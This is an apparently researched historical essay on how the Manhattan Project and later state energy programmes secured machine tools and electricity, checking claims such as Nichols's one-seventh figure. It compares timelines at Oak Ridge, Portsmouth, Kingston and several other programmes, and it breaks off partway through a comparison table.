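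The District obtained about 5,000 new machine tools and about 4,000 used ones. Early in 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bomb, needed 70 tools almost immediately, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The WPB could have diverted new tools from other buyers, but that would have hurt other important programmes. The District's Washington office looked for second-hand tools instead, and learned that the government was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island, which had hundreds of machine tools.

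Other agencies, especially the Navy, wanted the same 70 tools. The District stationed an officer in the Brewster plant to stop anyone from removing them and kept Army trucks ready to leave for New Mexico. It got all 70 after a series of meetings, by compromising on some points and helping its rivals find what they needed elsewhere. The tools it eventually took from Brewster, including others for Oak Ridge, were worth $600,000, but the District considered the time saved much more important.

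The District got its construction machinery the same way. At one point it had more than 12,000 pieces in use, nearly all transferred from other war construction projects. War plant construction declined steadily during 1944, which probably made the later transfers easier. The builders also used brick, concrete and tile instead of steel where they could. To fill one order for 80,000 pounds of stainless steel, staff canvassed warehouses over a wide area and bought two, three or four pieces at a time.

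These methods took officers and clerks a great deal of work, and they depended on finding existing supplies. Officials could put silver in the Treasury or lathes in a closing factory to better use, but new generators had to come from a manufacturer.

### What the priority cost other programmes

The clearest case of interference was at a government-owned plant that Allis-Chalmers ran, which made blowers (pumps) and some of the electrical equipment for the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. In July 1943 and again in March 1944 production was badly behind, and the company suggested that other buyers' orders might be getting in the way. The WPB froze delivery schedules in the project's favour. In April 1944 nearly $10 million worth of the equipment received AAA ratings. By July the Allis-Chalmers plant was still clearly going to miss its schedule, so the board issued an overriding directive,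 but production continued to lag.

Late that month, officials from the company, the District, the WPB, the Navy and the Maritime Commission met in Milwaukee. They concluded that the plant needed about 300 more machinists, who would have to come from the company's main works. A directive of 4 August transferred them and scheduled the remaining 4,880 blowers through March 1945. The Navy and the Maritime Commission presumably attended because the main works was also producing for them. Losing the machinists must have slowed some of that work, though the Manhattan District's history does not record by how much.

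The Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago made better transformers and filters than anyone else, so almost every part of the project bought from it. By the spring of 1944 it held more than 100 of the project's orders with AAA ratings, and each contractor and area officer insisted that his job was the most important to the war effort. The WPB division that supervised Thordarson could not settle the matter, because it had not issued any of the AAA ratings and knew nothing about them.

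The top priority rating was rare nationally, but managers at Thordarson's factory could no longer use it to decide which orders to fill first. The District then scheduled virtually all of the factory's output for about a year, much as the WPB had done for whole industries. On some occasions it let work for other programmes go ahead after a careful check.

The rating also changed how the project's own people behaved. The principal contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's top job and expected somebody to get them whatever they needed. The pace made this worse, since research, construction and production all ran at full speed at the same time. The District had to deal with "countless last minute procurements", and practically all of them needed a AAA rating, a directive or some other special treatment.

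The WPB and the Army's supply command complained about this constantly. The District told its officers to order as soon as they knew their full requirements, and it screened requests for directives more carefully. But it could not remove the cause, because contractors correctly expected to be served first.

It is hard to say how much all of this hurt the rest of the war effort. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, assured the chairman of the War Production Board that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programmes. But he was asking for a firmer priority in the same letter, which gave him a motive to play down the interference. The Manhattan District's history gives examples of delays to other programmes but no total. Because it was meant to show that the District had kept such delays to a minimum, the problems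 it does report, such as the board's constant complaints, are fairly strong evidence that the interference was real, though not that any other programme suffered badly.

Patterson's letter also shows that the project had to defend its first place in the queue. He wrote that publicity about landing craft and high-octane petrol had begun to slow the project's work. Manufacturers and officials had heard about those programmes, but the District could not publicise its own.

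### What a priority can and cannot do

A priority puts one buyer ahead of others who want the same goods. That can save months when a factory can make the goods but is busy with other orders, as General Electric was. Going first was probably essential to the project's speed, and the District said that it could not have succeeded otherwise.

Giving an order priority does not immediately increase a factory's output, and may reduce it if staff have to keep rearranging their work. The blowers had a frozen schedule, AAA ratings and a directive, but they were still late because the plant had too few machinists.

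The District did increase its suppliers' output in some cases, but by other means. It bought them production equipment and recruited workers. It also looked for new suppliers and standardized its requirements so that factories could make fewer types of item. Other war agencies often benefited, particularly from the extra capacity for valves, vacuum tubes and glassware.

Over time, priority ratings can help output grow by sending machine tools and steel to new factories first. That growth still needs idle workers and materials, and the United States had plenty of both when it began to mobilize. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts five million unemployed at the end of 1941. He argues that American war production was no miracle, because the country had abundant raw materials, good transport, a large skilled workforce and two oceans that kept bombers away. According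 to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, war production rose from 2 per cent of national output in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1943, and almost all of it came from growth in total output and a fall in civilian investment.

By 1944 labour was the main constraint, and local committees ranked factories to decide which should get workers first. The Manhattan Project was at the top of their national list. When Allis-Chalmers needed 300 machinists that August, the machinists had to come from another plant.

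## How much electricity did the Manhattan Project need, and how quickly did it get it?

The uranium works at Oak Ridge, once fully running, used about one per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the Manhattan District from 1943, put the share at one-seventh in his 1987 autobiography, and *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's short official history, repeats that figure. A one-seventh share would have required the government to find more than 4 GW for a single site in under three years.

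### Reed's correction

The physicist Cameron Reed thought the claim improbable and checked it against official records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Oak Ridge's busiest month was August 1945, when it used about 200 million kWh. The country generated an average of 272.8 billion kWh a year from 1943 to 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9 per cent. The War Production Board's lower figure for 1944, 231 billion kWh, probably leaves out electricity that factories generated for themselves. Using that figure raises the share only to 1.0 per cent.

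A rougher check supports the same conclusion. One-seventh of a month's national output would have been about 3,200 million kWh, an average of 4,400 MW. The TVA, which supplied Oak Ridge, had 2,507 MW of generating capacity in August 1945, so it would have produced less than 1,900 million kWh that month even if all its dams and steam plants had run at full output day and night.

Nichols was probably thinking of the TVA, not the whole country. By mid-1945 the lines and substations at Oak Ridge could deliver up to 310 MW, just over 12 per cent, or about an eighth, of the TVA's 2,507 MW. That is slightly less than a seventh, and Reed only suspects this explanation, but confusing a regional power system with the national one would account for an error of that size.

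The site could draw at most 310 MW at any moment. In August 1945 it used 200 million kWh over 744 hours, an average of 269 MW. That was 87 per cent of its maximum, and few customers use electricity that steadily.

The Manhattan District's *Clinton Engineer Works, Central Facilities*, part of the Army's 1947 history of the project, gives the planned split of the site's electricity. Of the three enrichment plants, Y-12 was to get 200 MW, the gaseous diffusion plant K-25 was to get 80 MW, and S-50 was to get 6 MW. The town of Oak Ridge, which had about 75,000 people in the summer of 1945, was to get 23 MW. The remaining 1 MW or so was for Clinton Laboratories, which made small amounts of plutonium.

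This was still a very large load for the 1940s. Y-12 alone used 1.6 billion kWh between November 1943 and July 1945, about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. The War Production Board put the electricity needed to make a ton of aluminium at 20,000 kWh, so Oak Ridge's consumption in August 1945 would have been enough for 10,000 tons. But Berg and Ho estimate that a single national AI training effort would need 7.4 GW, which is 24 times what Oak Ridge could draw. The one-seventh figure therefore makes the precedent look much closer in scale than it is.

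The electricity was also cheap. From October 1943 to December 1946 the site bought or generated 4.7 billion kWh for $18.3 million, or about 0.4 cents per kWh, while building K-25 cost $500 million. The Army's difficulty was getting power to the right place on time.

### A site chosen for its electricity

The Army solved much of that problem by choosing where to build. In 1942 its planners wanted a site of at least 200 square miles between the Alleghenies and the Rocky Mountains, with 370,000 gallons of water a minute and 100 to 150 MW of electricity. They considered places near Chicago, near Shasta Dam in California, in Washington state and in the Tennessee Valley. According to the Manhattan District, the need for abundant, continuous power was the most important reason for building in the TVA's territory. General Groves's first major decision was to pick Oak Ridge in September 1942, according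 to *Oak Ridge*, a page by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

One of the TVA's high-voltage lines, from Norris Dam to the Watts Bar power stations, already ran along the northern edge of the site and partly inside it, and had enough spare capacity for the first plants. The TVA cut the line and extended it about 3.6 miles to a new substation called Elza No. 1, charging its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The TVA began the extension and the Army's contractor began the substation on 7 February 1943, and both were complete on 15 June.

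Y-12 soon outgrew this connection, so the TVA built a second supply, 14 miles of line from Fort Loudoun Dam, between 20 January and 1 July 1944. It then built another line from Fort Loudoun to K-25 between August and December 1944. Because the schedule for the K-25 line was unusually short, the Army lent construction equipment and helped find workers with scarce skills.

A short transmission line is useful only if it connects to enough generating capacity. The TVA's capacity grew from 1,493 MW in November 1942, as planning for Oak Ridge began, to 2,507 MW in August 1945. The increase of 1,014 MW was more than three times the most Oak Ridge could draw.

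Most of the early expansion was for aluminium production rather than the Manhattan Project. The Aluminum Company of America's works south of Knoxville was then the largest aluminium plant in the world, and the air force that Roosevelt wanted needed its metal. TVA's *Powering World War II* describes two dams that TVA built quickly, largely for aluminium. Cherokee Dam took 16 months, a year less than planned, and Douglas Dam took 12 months and 17 days. Congress had approved another dam, Fontana, before Pearl Harbor. TVA wrote the account with pride in its own work, but the construction times are specific enough to trust.

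The Manhattan Project therefore drew on a power system that had been expanding for war since before the Manhattan District existed. The 1944 cuts in aluminium production may also have helped, though it is unclear how much of the power they freed was in the Tennessee Valley. If the Army had needed a new dam, building it would have added a year even at the TVA's fastest pace, and design and transmission lines would have added more.

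In April 1945 the Army and the TVA met in Knoxville to discuss a further 145 MW, which the site expected to need by February 1946 and the existing facilities could not carry. The TVA estimated that strengthening its own system would cost about $2 million, of which the Army agreed to pay roughly $600,000. After Japan surrendered, the plants cut production. Most of the work was dropped at a meeting on 19 September, so it is not known how quickly the TVA could have delivered the extra power.

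Hanford also got power from dams the government already owned. In January 1943 the Defense Plants Corporation, a federal agency setting up war factories in the region, asked the Bonneville Power Administration to supply a new "mystery load" there, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams were already attracting new metal and chemical plants to the Pacific Northwest. As at Oak Ridge, the project joined war industries that had come for cheap hydroelectric power.

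### The K-25 powerhouse

The TVA supplied only part of Oak Ridge's electricity. K-25 got its own coal-fired power station, and the Manhattan District's *Gaseous Diffusion (K-25) Project* gives the reasons. A power interruption would have severely disrupted the plant's output, and guards could protect a station inside the fence more easily than miles of transmission line, which a saboteur or a storm could cut. The TVA had little power to spare locally, because other works on the site and nearby had already taken large amounts. K-25 also needed much of its power at unusual frequencies.

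K-25 needed power at unusual frequencies because it was being built before its design was finished. The plant used thousands of pumps to push uranium gas through porous barriers, and in early 1943 the engineers did not know how fast the pumps should turn. The speed of an ordinary alternating-current motor depends on the frequency of its supply. A four-pole motor turns at about 1,800 revolutions a minute on the standard American supply of 60 cycles a second, 1,350 on 45 cycles, and 1,950 on 65. A power station that could vary its frequency would let the engineers install the motors first and settle the speeds later.

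The project used steam turbines of standard design to generate each frequency it needed directly. Converting ordinary 60-cycle power would have required new development work on rotating converters of the necessary size, and the large manufacturers agreed that electronic converters would take too long to perfect. In the final arrangement, most of the variable-frequency machines ran between 45 and 65 cycles, and two ran between 90 and 130.

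Work on the powerhouse began on 31 May 1943, according to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, though the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area* gives 1 June. Workers did not break ground for the main process buildings until September. The powerhouse came first partly because generating equipment took so long to obtain. Another reason was that the government could sell the station to the TVA if gaseous diffusion failed, whereas almost nothing else at K-25 would have had a buyer.

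The Army shortened the wait for equipment by taking over machines that others had ordered. Commonwealth Edison had ordered two suitable boilers for a Chicago power station but cancelled them at the War Production Board's request, with much of the design work already done. With the board's approval, the project took them over and ordered a matching third, which served as a spare because two were enough for normal running. K-25 also needed ten turbine generators for its loads around 60 cycles. Most were already on order for other buyers, some of them partly built, and the board redirected them to Oak Ridge. Allis-Chalmers supplied four more for the higher frequencies.

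Workers began installing the first boiler in October 1943 and the first turbine in mid-December. Engineers began testing on 9 March 1944, and the first turbine was in service by 15 April, ten and a half months after work began. The finished station had 14 turbines with a combined capacity of 238 MW, according to the K-25 History Center, compared with 132 MW at Norris Dam.

Ten and a half months is impressive for a large power station, but American industry would have needed longer to build one from nothing, because factories had done part of the work before the project placed an order. Other buyers presumably had to wait for their machines or go without, so the country's generating capacity grew less than Oak Ridge's did.

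Much of the flexibility turned out to be unnecessary. K-25 eventually ran on 60 cycles everywhere except in one section, which used 120. When the Army added a second diffusion plant, K-27, it designed the whole plant for constant 60-cycle power, most of it from the TVA. Planning for variable frequencies was still useful in 1943, because it let construction go ahead before the question about the pumps was answered.

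### Steam for a plant nobody had planned

In 1944 the powerhouse proved most useful for a purpose its designers had not foreseen, a method of uranium enrichment called liquid thermal diffusion. Officials had rejected the method in 1940 and 1942. It involves filling the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one with a uranium compound. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 tend to drift towards the hot wall, and those with uranium-238 towards the cold one. The method is simple but needs a great deal of steam. Officials gave it another chance in the summer of 1944 because K-25 still had no satisfactory barrier and they feared missing their deadlines.

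The Army put the new plant, S-50, next to the K-25 powerhouse, which had steam available. The plant had 2,142 columns in 21 racks. The H. K. Ferguson Company broke ground on 6 July 1944 and sent its first slightly enriched uranium to Y-12 by the end of October, less than four months later. Gosling describes the plant as almost complete the following winter, so it must still have been unfinished in October.

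Steam that heated S-50 could not drive the turbines. The Army therefore needed more electricity from outside, so the TVA built the line from Fort Loudoun to K-25 that autumn. The powerhouse and the TVA's system had become backups for each other. The supply contract also let K-25 send surplus electricity to the TVA, which would credit the Army at the actual cost of generation.

The Army could not have built S-50 so quickly without steam from K-25's boilers. The Army later had to build a separate steam plant for S-50 because K-25 was starting to need the boilers itself.

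### Designing and building at the same time

Most industrial projects move from research to a small pilot plant, then to design and construction. The Manhattan Project overlapped all of these stages, and K-25 is the extreme case. By March 1943 its designers had a general layout but could not finish the design, because the barrier and the seals did not exist yet. Builders started the process buildings that September anyway. Officials chose a type of barrier in January 1944, but in April engineers were testing the first few stages of the plant without acceptable barriers. A solution to the barrier problem was not in sight until late that year. Production began in February 1945 in the parts of the plant that were ready.

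If the builders had waited for a working barrier, they would have started in late 1944, and K-25 would have contributed nothing before the war ended. But building the plant while the barrier was still in development meant committing money before anyone knew what the plant needed. In December 1942, Roosevelt approved a cost estimate of $100 million, a fifth of the final cost.

The project also enriched uranium in three ways and made plutonium as well, so that no single failure could stop the bomb. During the winter of 1944–45 Nichols linked the three enrichment plants in a complicated schedule to maximize their combined output. S-50 at first fed Y-12 directly. By April 1945 K-25 was producing uranium with 1.1 per cent uranium-235, a higher concentration than S-50 could reach, so all of S-50's output went into K-25 instead.

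This provided only partial insurance, because the plants depended on each other. Y-12 used Alpha separators for the first stage of enrichment and Beta separators for the last. Its engineers had counted on K-25 to supply material rich enough for the Beta units. When the barrier trouble made that impossible, K-25's output had to go through the Alpha units first, which required extensive redesign of their tanks, doors and liners.

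Much of the effort was wasted. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account, admits that carrying out plutonium research, design and construction at the same time caused "a certain amount of confusion and inefficiency". Scientists had to investigate possible causes of failure even when serious trouble was very unlikely. Smyth thought a large percentage of their results from 1943 and 1944 would never be used, at least for their original purpose.

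Private companies did nearly all of this work in government-owned plants. Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran K-25, which Kellex had designed. DuPont designed and built the Clinton plutonium plant without profit, according to the Manhattan District. The government paid for the plants and carried the risk that they would not work, so companies did not have to decide whether the investment was sound and could start hiring before the terms of a normal commercial project would have been clear.

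The arrangement also let the Army use companies that already had engineers, buyers and recruiters, though even these were stretched. Stone & Webster, which built much of Oak Ridge, gave up planning the town in February 1943 to concentrate on the plants. The Army took on as many contractors as it could to build the town, partly because each had its own sources of labour.

### The first racetracks fail

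Y-12 had power long before it could use it. Elza No. 1 was in service in July 1943, but the first separators did not start until the autumn. Engineers had arranged the magnets and vacuum tanks in large ovals called racetracks without first running a pilot plant. Gosling reports that between October and mid-December, the magnets pulled the tanks of the first Alpha racetrack out of line, and the tanks leaked. Welds and circuits failed, and operators made frequent mistakes. The worst fault was in the magnet coils, which short-circuited because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil.

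Groves came on 15 December and shut the racetrack down, and the coils went back to Allis-Chalmers for cleaning. The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944, with changes meant to prevent the same faults, but did little better. All its tanks ran for at least short periods, but repairs could not keep up with the breakdowns. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent uranium-235. That was enough to send samples to Los Alamos and supply the first Beta unit, but far too little for a weapon. The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. The Beta building opened on 11 March, but it separated the uranium so poorly that the equipment needed a complete redesign.

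Gosling blames the lack of a pilot plant. That explanation is very likely right about the coils, since a few weeks of running a smaller magnet might have revealed the dirty oil. It is harder to judge whether a pilot plant would have saved time overall, because building and running one would also have taken months, and the project lost four months. By the winter of 1944–45, Y-12 had nine Alpha and three Beta racetracks working, still below their designed output but increasingly reliable.

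Without the TVA's lines, there could have been no plant at Oak Ridge in 1943, and a power interruption would have been very damaging. But at both Y-12 and K-25, the new technology took longer to get working than the power supply. Y-12 had power about nine months before its first four racetracks ran together, and K-25's first turbine was ready ten months before the plant produced anything.

### Start and completion dates

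Except for Hanford's, the dates below come from the Army's history, the Energy Department, Gosling and the K-25 History Center. Hanford's period runs from the request to Bonneville to the summer of 1944, when the site was ready to operate, according to the Manhattan District. Both Y-12 rows count from the start of work on its power connection.

| Site | Load or capacity | Start | First operation | Months elapsed |
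|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, first power connection | Part of Y-12's eventual 200 MW | 7 February 1943 | July 1943 | 5 |
| Y-12, first four Alpha racetracks together | Part of Y-12's eventual 200 MW | 7 February 1943 | April 1944 | 14 |
| Y-12 extension, line from Fort Loudoun | Part of Y-12's eventual 200 MW | 20 January 1944 | July 1944 | 5 |
| K-25 powerhouse | 238 MW of generating capacity | 31 May 1943 | 15 April 1944 (first turbine) | 10½ |
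| K-25 process plant | 80 MW planned | September 1943 | February 1945 | 17 |
| S-50 | 6 MW, plus steam | 6 July 1944 | End of October 1944 | Just under 4 |
| Hanford | Undisclosed "mystery load" | January 1943 | Summer 1944 | About 18 |

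## Did other state energy programmes move as fast?

The Manhattan Project got its electricity quickly mainly because it joined a power system that was already expanding and took over machines that other buyers had ordered. Governments have run other urgent energy programmes with less of that help, and the results varied widely. One programme brought a uranium plant to full operation six months early, while another closed after less than six years, having paid for only a handful of projects. The closest comparison is the Manhattan Project's successor in the 1950s, which needed far more power than the wartime plants.

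### New uranium plants for the Cold War

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the Army's atomic plants. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman then ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The Korean War began in June 1950, and from October the AEC expanded every stage of weapons production. It enlarged the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and built two more, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio.

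Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, treats the choice of Paducah as part of the commission's response to the Korean War. *Time* reported that the plant would cost $500 million and stand on 5,000 acres outside a city of 32,430 people. Speed mattered a lot in the choice. The commission picked Paducah partly because the government already owned the land, according to the Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017). But the area had too little housing, and repeated strikes delayed construction.

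The commission took longer over Portsmouth. It began a nationwide search in October 1951, looking mainly for cheap and plentiful electricity, water, labour and flat land. By December the surveyors had seven areas left, from Shreveport in Louisiana to Kansas City. Only the three in the Ohio River valley had enough power to run the plant until it had its own power stations.

The choice among those three depended on labour and local opinion. Louisville dropped out after its business and civic groups protested against an atomic plant. Cincinnati became the favourite, but workers at the commission's nearby Fernald uranium plant were in a dispute over wages. The surveyors had ranked Portsmouth a weak third because it had poor roads and no large city nearby, but its unions wanted the jobs and offered terms that the commission liked. The commission announced on 12 August 1952 that it had chosen Portsmouth.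 The same day, the government filed to take the farmland by compulsory purchase, so that nobody could buy it first and raise the price.

Workers broke ground on 18 November 1952. The plant made its first enriched uranium in 1954 and reached full operation in March 1956, 40 months after the start and six months ahead of schedule. Employment at the site peaked at 22,500 in 1954. The builders handed over each section when they finished it, as at K-25, so production could begin in one part of a building while construction continued in another.

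Portsmouth resembled K-25 only in part, because its engineers already had a working barrier and were building an improved version of a process that had run for about seven years. The Department of Energy reports that Portsmouth had about the same production capacity as the expanded Oak Ridge plant, with nearly 800 fewer stages. The main risks at Portsmouth were strikes, late deliveries and electricity, whereas K-25's builders had begun construction while the process could still have failed.

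### Kingston and Shawnee

The electricity came from new coal-fired stations, because hydroelectric dams could not supply the additional power the commission needed. The TVA had already begun its first large post-war steam plant in 1949, after concluding that dams could not keep up with demand. On 1 December 1950 Truman asked Congress for money to start another at Kingston, Tennessee, close to Oak Ridge. Congress argued over $2.5 million of the $25 million request, settled on $24.5 million, and had a bill ready for the president's signature on 6 January 1951, 36 days after Truman's request.

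Kingston was the largest known steam plant in the world until 1963, and Oak Ridge took its entire net output. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965) gives its capacity as 1,600 MW, five times the most power Oak Ridge could draw during the war. The plant cost $198 million, or $124 per kilowatt, the lowest unit cost of any major TVA steam plant since the one built during the war.

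Construction of TVA's Kingston plant began on 30 April 1951, and the first generating unit entered commercial service on 8 February 1954, a little over 33 months later. That is three times as long as the K-25 powerhouse took to get its first turbine running. Unlike K-25, Kingston could not take over half-built machines from a cancelled project in Chicago. In December 1950, TVA officials had warned Congress that the international situation was already lengthening deliveries of generating equipment, and said they needed the plant to meet the demand expected in 1953. The first unit narrowly missed that target.

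Once the first unit worked, the others came quickly. Units 2, 3 and 4, copies of the first, were all in service by 27 July 1954, so the plant added 600 MW in less than six months. Five larger units added another 1,000 MW between January and December 1955. The TVA had originally planned four units but kept adding more as the commission's plans grew, which meant going back to Congress three more times. In 1952 the House cut $65 million from a TVA request that included two of the new units, and the Senate restored it in early July. President Eisenhower approved the money for the ninth unit on 27 July 1953, the day of the Korean armistice.

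The TVA also built the Shawnee plant near Paducah, which eventually had ten units and a capacity of 1,500 MW. Work started in January 1951. The first unit ran 27 months later, in April 1953, and the tenth entered service in October 1956. Across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois, five private utilities were building a station for the same customer through a joint company called Electric Energy, Inc.

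People at the time saw Shawnee and Joppa as a race between public and private power. The private plant was supposed to start three months earlier. In a lecture that Time reported, the TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, said that late equipment and labour trouble had caused both projects to miss their dates. Clapp wanted to show that private companies were no more efficient than the government, but he was also admitting that the TVA's own plant was late. The manufacturers were probably the common cause, since the two builders had different owners, financing and staff but bought from the same small industry.

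### Private utilities with one federal customer

For Portsmouth's electricity, the commission turned to private companies alone. Time reported that the plant would use more electricity than New York City. Supplying it had seemed too big a job for private industry, it said, until the commission asked 15 power companies to combine and they "jumped at the chance". The companies formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation on 1 October 1952, and two weeks later it signed a 25-year contract to supply the commission.

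The contract let a company with few assets borrow heavily. Its owners had put in $20 million, and it proposed to sell $420 million in bonds and notes, one of the largest private utility financings up to then. Lenders presumably cared less about the company itself than about its customer, the federal government, which had promised to buy the company's electricity for 25 years. In July 1953 the company and its owners signed a second agreement, under which the owners would buy any electricity the commission did not use. The owners' own customers could absorb at least some of it.

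According to the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, its two stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, have a combined capacity of about 2,390 MW. Both started running in 1955, two to just over three years after the company was formed, and were the largest power plants private industry had ever built. Five of Clifty Creek's six identical units entered service in 1955 and the sixth in 1956. The power reached Portsmouth over 330,000-volt lines, which equalled the American voltage record.

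Portsmouth had started production in 1954, before either station was ready. It must have first run on electricity from the region's existing utilities, which is why the surveyors had insisted on an area with spare power. The commission could therefore wait for the new stations without delaying the plant.

The private route avoided the yearly fights over appropriations that the TVA went through, but it may have cost more. The planned $440 million was about $184 per kilowatt, against $124 at Kingston. However, the private total was a financing plan that had to cover hundreds of miles of high-voltage lines, so the gap is weak evidence about efficiency. The government remained the customer until April 2003, when the Department of Energy ended the contract, and the owners have taken all the output since. Soon after the original deal, continuing rivalry between public and private power led to the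 Dixon–Yates affair, a scandal over another private contract to supply electricity on the commission's account.

### How much of the country's electricity the programme used

In a passage of *Dark Sun* reproduced in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes writes that the commission used 6.7 per cent of all US electricity by 1957. Given the trouble with Nichols's one-seventh, this figure needs checking.

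American utilities generated roughly 630 TWh in 1957, and factories' own generators brought the national total to a little over 700 TWh. A 6.7 per cent share would be about 42 TWh of the utilities' output or 48 TWh of the total, an average of 4.8 to 5.5 GW over the year. Kingston, Shawnee and the two Ohio Valley stations had a combined capacity of about 5.5 GW. They would have supplied the commission with less than that on average, because no station runs at full output all year and Shawnee's power may not all have gone to Paducah. But the commission also bought power from Joppa, and its plutonium reactors in Washington state and South Carolina had other suppliers.

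So the claim is plausible. This check tests only its size and can't replace the commission's own meter readings, but it would have caught an error like Nichols's, which was too large by a factor of about 15. The claim also fits an earlier figure from American Heritage, which puts the atomic plants' share at 2.5 per cent in 1953, before Kingston and the Ohio Valley stations started.

By Reed's calculation, Oak Ridge used 0.9 per cent of national electricity output in August 1945. The 1950s programme took a share about seven times as large, and national output had more than doubled by then. Berg and Ho expect a national AI training effort to need several gigawatts. For a project of that size, the 1950s programme is a much closer match in scale than the wartime one.

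The build-up used other scarce goods as well. Rhodes reports that construction needed more than 11 per cent of the country's annual nickel production, 34 per cent of its stainless steel and 33 per cent of its hydrofluoric acid. He puts the commission's capital investment at $1.4 billion in 1947 and almost $9 billion in 1955. Time, reporting the commission's own tenth-anniversary account, gave $1.2 billion and almost $7 billion. By either count, the investment grew about sixfold.

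The programme was a success by most standards, but only Shawnee's earliest capacity was running when fighting stopped in the Korean War, which had prompted the programme. Kingston's first unit was more than six months away, and Portsmouth had produced nothing. The delay hardly mattered, because the commission was also arming against the Soviet Union and still wanted the uranium. A state programme can be late and still succeed if its customer still needs what it produces.

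### Two plants that missed the First World War

Ontario began building the Queenston-Chippawa plant in 1917, when munitions factories were using more power than ever. The provincial power commission planned to carry water by canal from above Niagara Falls to a powerhouse several miles downstream, where the drop was greater. The first unit started on 28 December 1921, more than three years after the armistice. A yearbook republished by Statistics Canada gives the original estimate as $10.5 million and the cost of the finished plant, with nine units, as about $76 million.

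According to the yearbook, high wages and prices raised the cost, and the commission also enlarged the plant along the way. It is hard to say how much of the sevenfold increase was a true overrun, since the province ended up with a bigger plant than it had first costed. The plant came too late for the shell factories, but it found users in Ontario's towns. Customers of the public system took about 100,000 horsepower in 1915 and 482,000 in December 1925, the year the last two units started.

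The War Department's extension on the American side of the river had its first unit running in 19 months. But the company there already had a canal, water rights and a working plant, while Ontario had to dig a canal before it could generate anything.

The other miss was at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president build plants to make nitrates for explosives and dams to power them. Work on Wilson Dam started in 1918, and the war ended that November. In 1921 Congress stopped funding the dam, and construction halted for more than a year. Workers finished the dam in 1924, and it began generating electricity in 1925, seven years after construction started.

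By then there was no munitions programme to supply. Politicians spent the rest of the 1920s arguing about whether to sell the site, lease it or run it as a public power business, and Henry Ford was among the bidders. The argument ended in 1933, when Congress created the TVA and gave it the dam. The TVA's power system, which had begun with Wilson Dam, later supplied Oak Ridge, the site Army planners chose in 1942.

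### France's standard reactors

France started its programme after the 1973 oil shock, when it imported most of its oil and generated much of its electricity from oil. In March 1974 Pierre Messmer's government decided to build nuclear power stations as fast as industry could supply them. Électricité de France, the state-owned utility, was the only buyer, and one company, Framatome, built the reactors to a pressurized-water design licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. Électricité de France ordered them in series, starting with 34 reactors of about 900 MW each.

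The first reactors begun under the plan supplied electricity in 1980, about five and a half years after construction started. That was slower than Kingston, but the programme continued. Nuclear stations produced less than a tenth of France's electricity in 1973 and about three-quarters by 1990. Oil-fired stations covered the country's needs in the meantime, and the state gradually shut them or used them less.

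France's planners had overestimated demand, and by the late 1980s the country had more nuclear capacity than it could use well and was selling the surplus power abroad. The benefits of repetition also faded when engineers changed the design. The last series, at Chooz and Civaux, was larger and more French in design, with new control systems, and its first reactor reached the grid more than 12 years after construction began. The buyer, the builder and the political backing were largely the same as in 1974, so the new design and the lack of urgent need for the power seem to account for a good part of the delay.

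### The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The United States took a different route after its second oil shock in 1979. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to get private companies to make oil and gas substitutes from coal and oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. The targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The corporation had close to $20 billion to commit at first, and Congress expected to provide more. It could guarantee loans, or agree a minimum price with a producer and pay the difference if the market price fell below it.

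A price guarantee works well when a technology is ready and investors worry only about market prices. Suppose a plant can make a barrel for $50 and the corporation guarantees $50. If oil sells for $35, the government pays $15 a barrel. If oil falls to $15, the government pays $35, and each barrel is worth less to the country because imported oil is cheap and plentiful. Falling oil prices therefore made the policy more expensive and weakened the reason for it.

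Oil sold for more than $30 a barrel in 1981 and less than $15 for much of 1986. Exxon abandoned its Colony shale project in Colorado in May 1982. Congress cut off the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's funds in December 1985, and the corporation closed in April 1986. It had supported only a few plants, mainly for turning coal into gas, and their output never came close to the targets.

Prices explain most of this, but the technology was also a problem. Union Oil built a shale plant in Colorado with a federal price guarantee, made under the Defense Production Act before the corporation was fully running. Its engineers struggled for years to run the equipment at the planned rate, and the company closed the plant in 1991. If oil had stayed expensive, the corporation would probably have produced some fuel, but much later than 1987.

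### The cases compared

Each programme had government backing and an emergency to justify it. Times in the table are measured to the first useful output unless otherwise noted.

| Programme | Goal | Buyer | Technology | Spare capacity at the start | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1943–45 | Uranium for a wartime bomb | US Army | Proven for power, unproven for enrichment | Yes, on the TVA's growing system | 5 months for the first power connection, 17 for K-25 | Delivered before the war ended |
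| US enrichment build-up, 1950–57 | Uranium for a larger arsenal | AEC | Proven | Some, enough to start Portsmouth | 27 months for Shawnee, 33 for Kingston, 40 for Portsmouth at full operation | Delivered, mostly after the Korean War |
| Queenston-Chippawa, 1917–25 | Power for munitions | Munitions plants, then Ontario towns | Proven, on a larger scale | Little | Over 4 years | Missed the war, useful afterwards |
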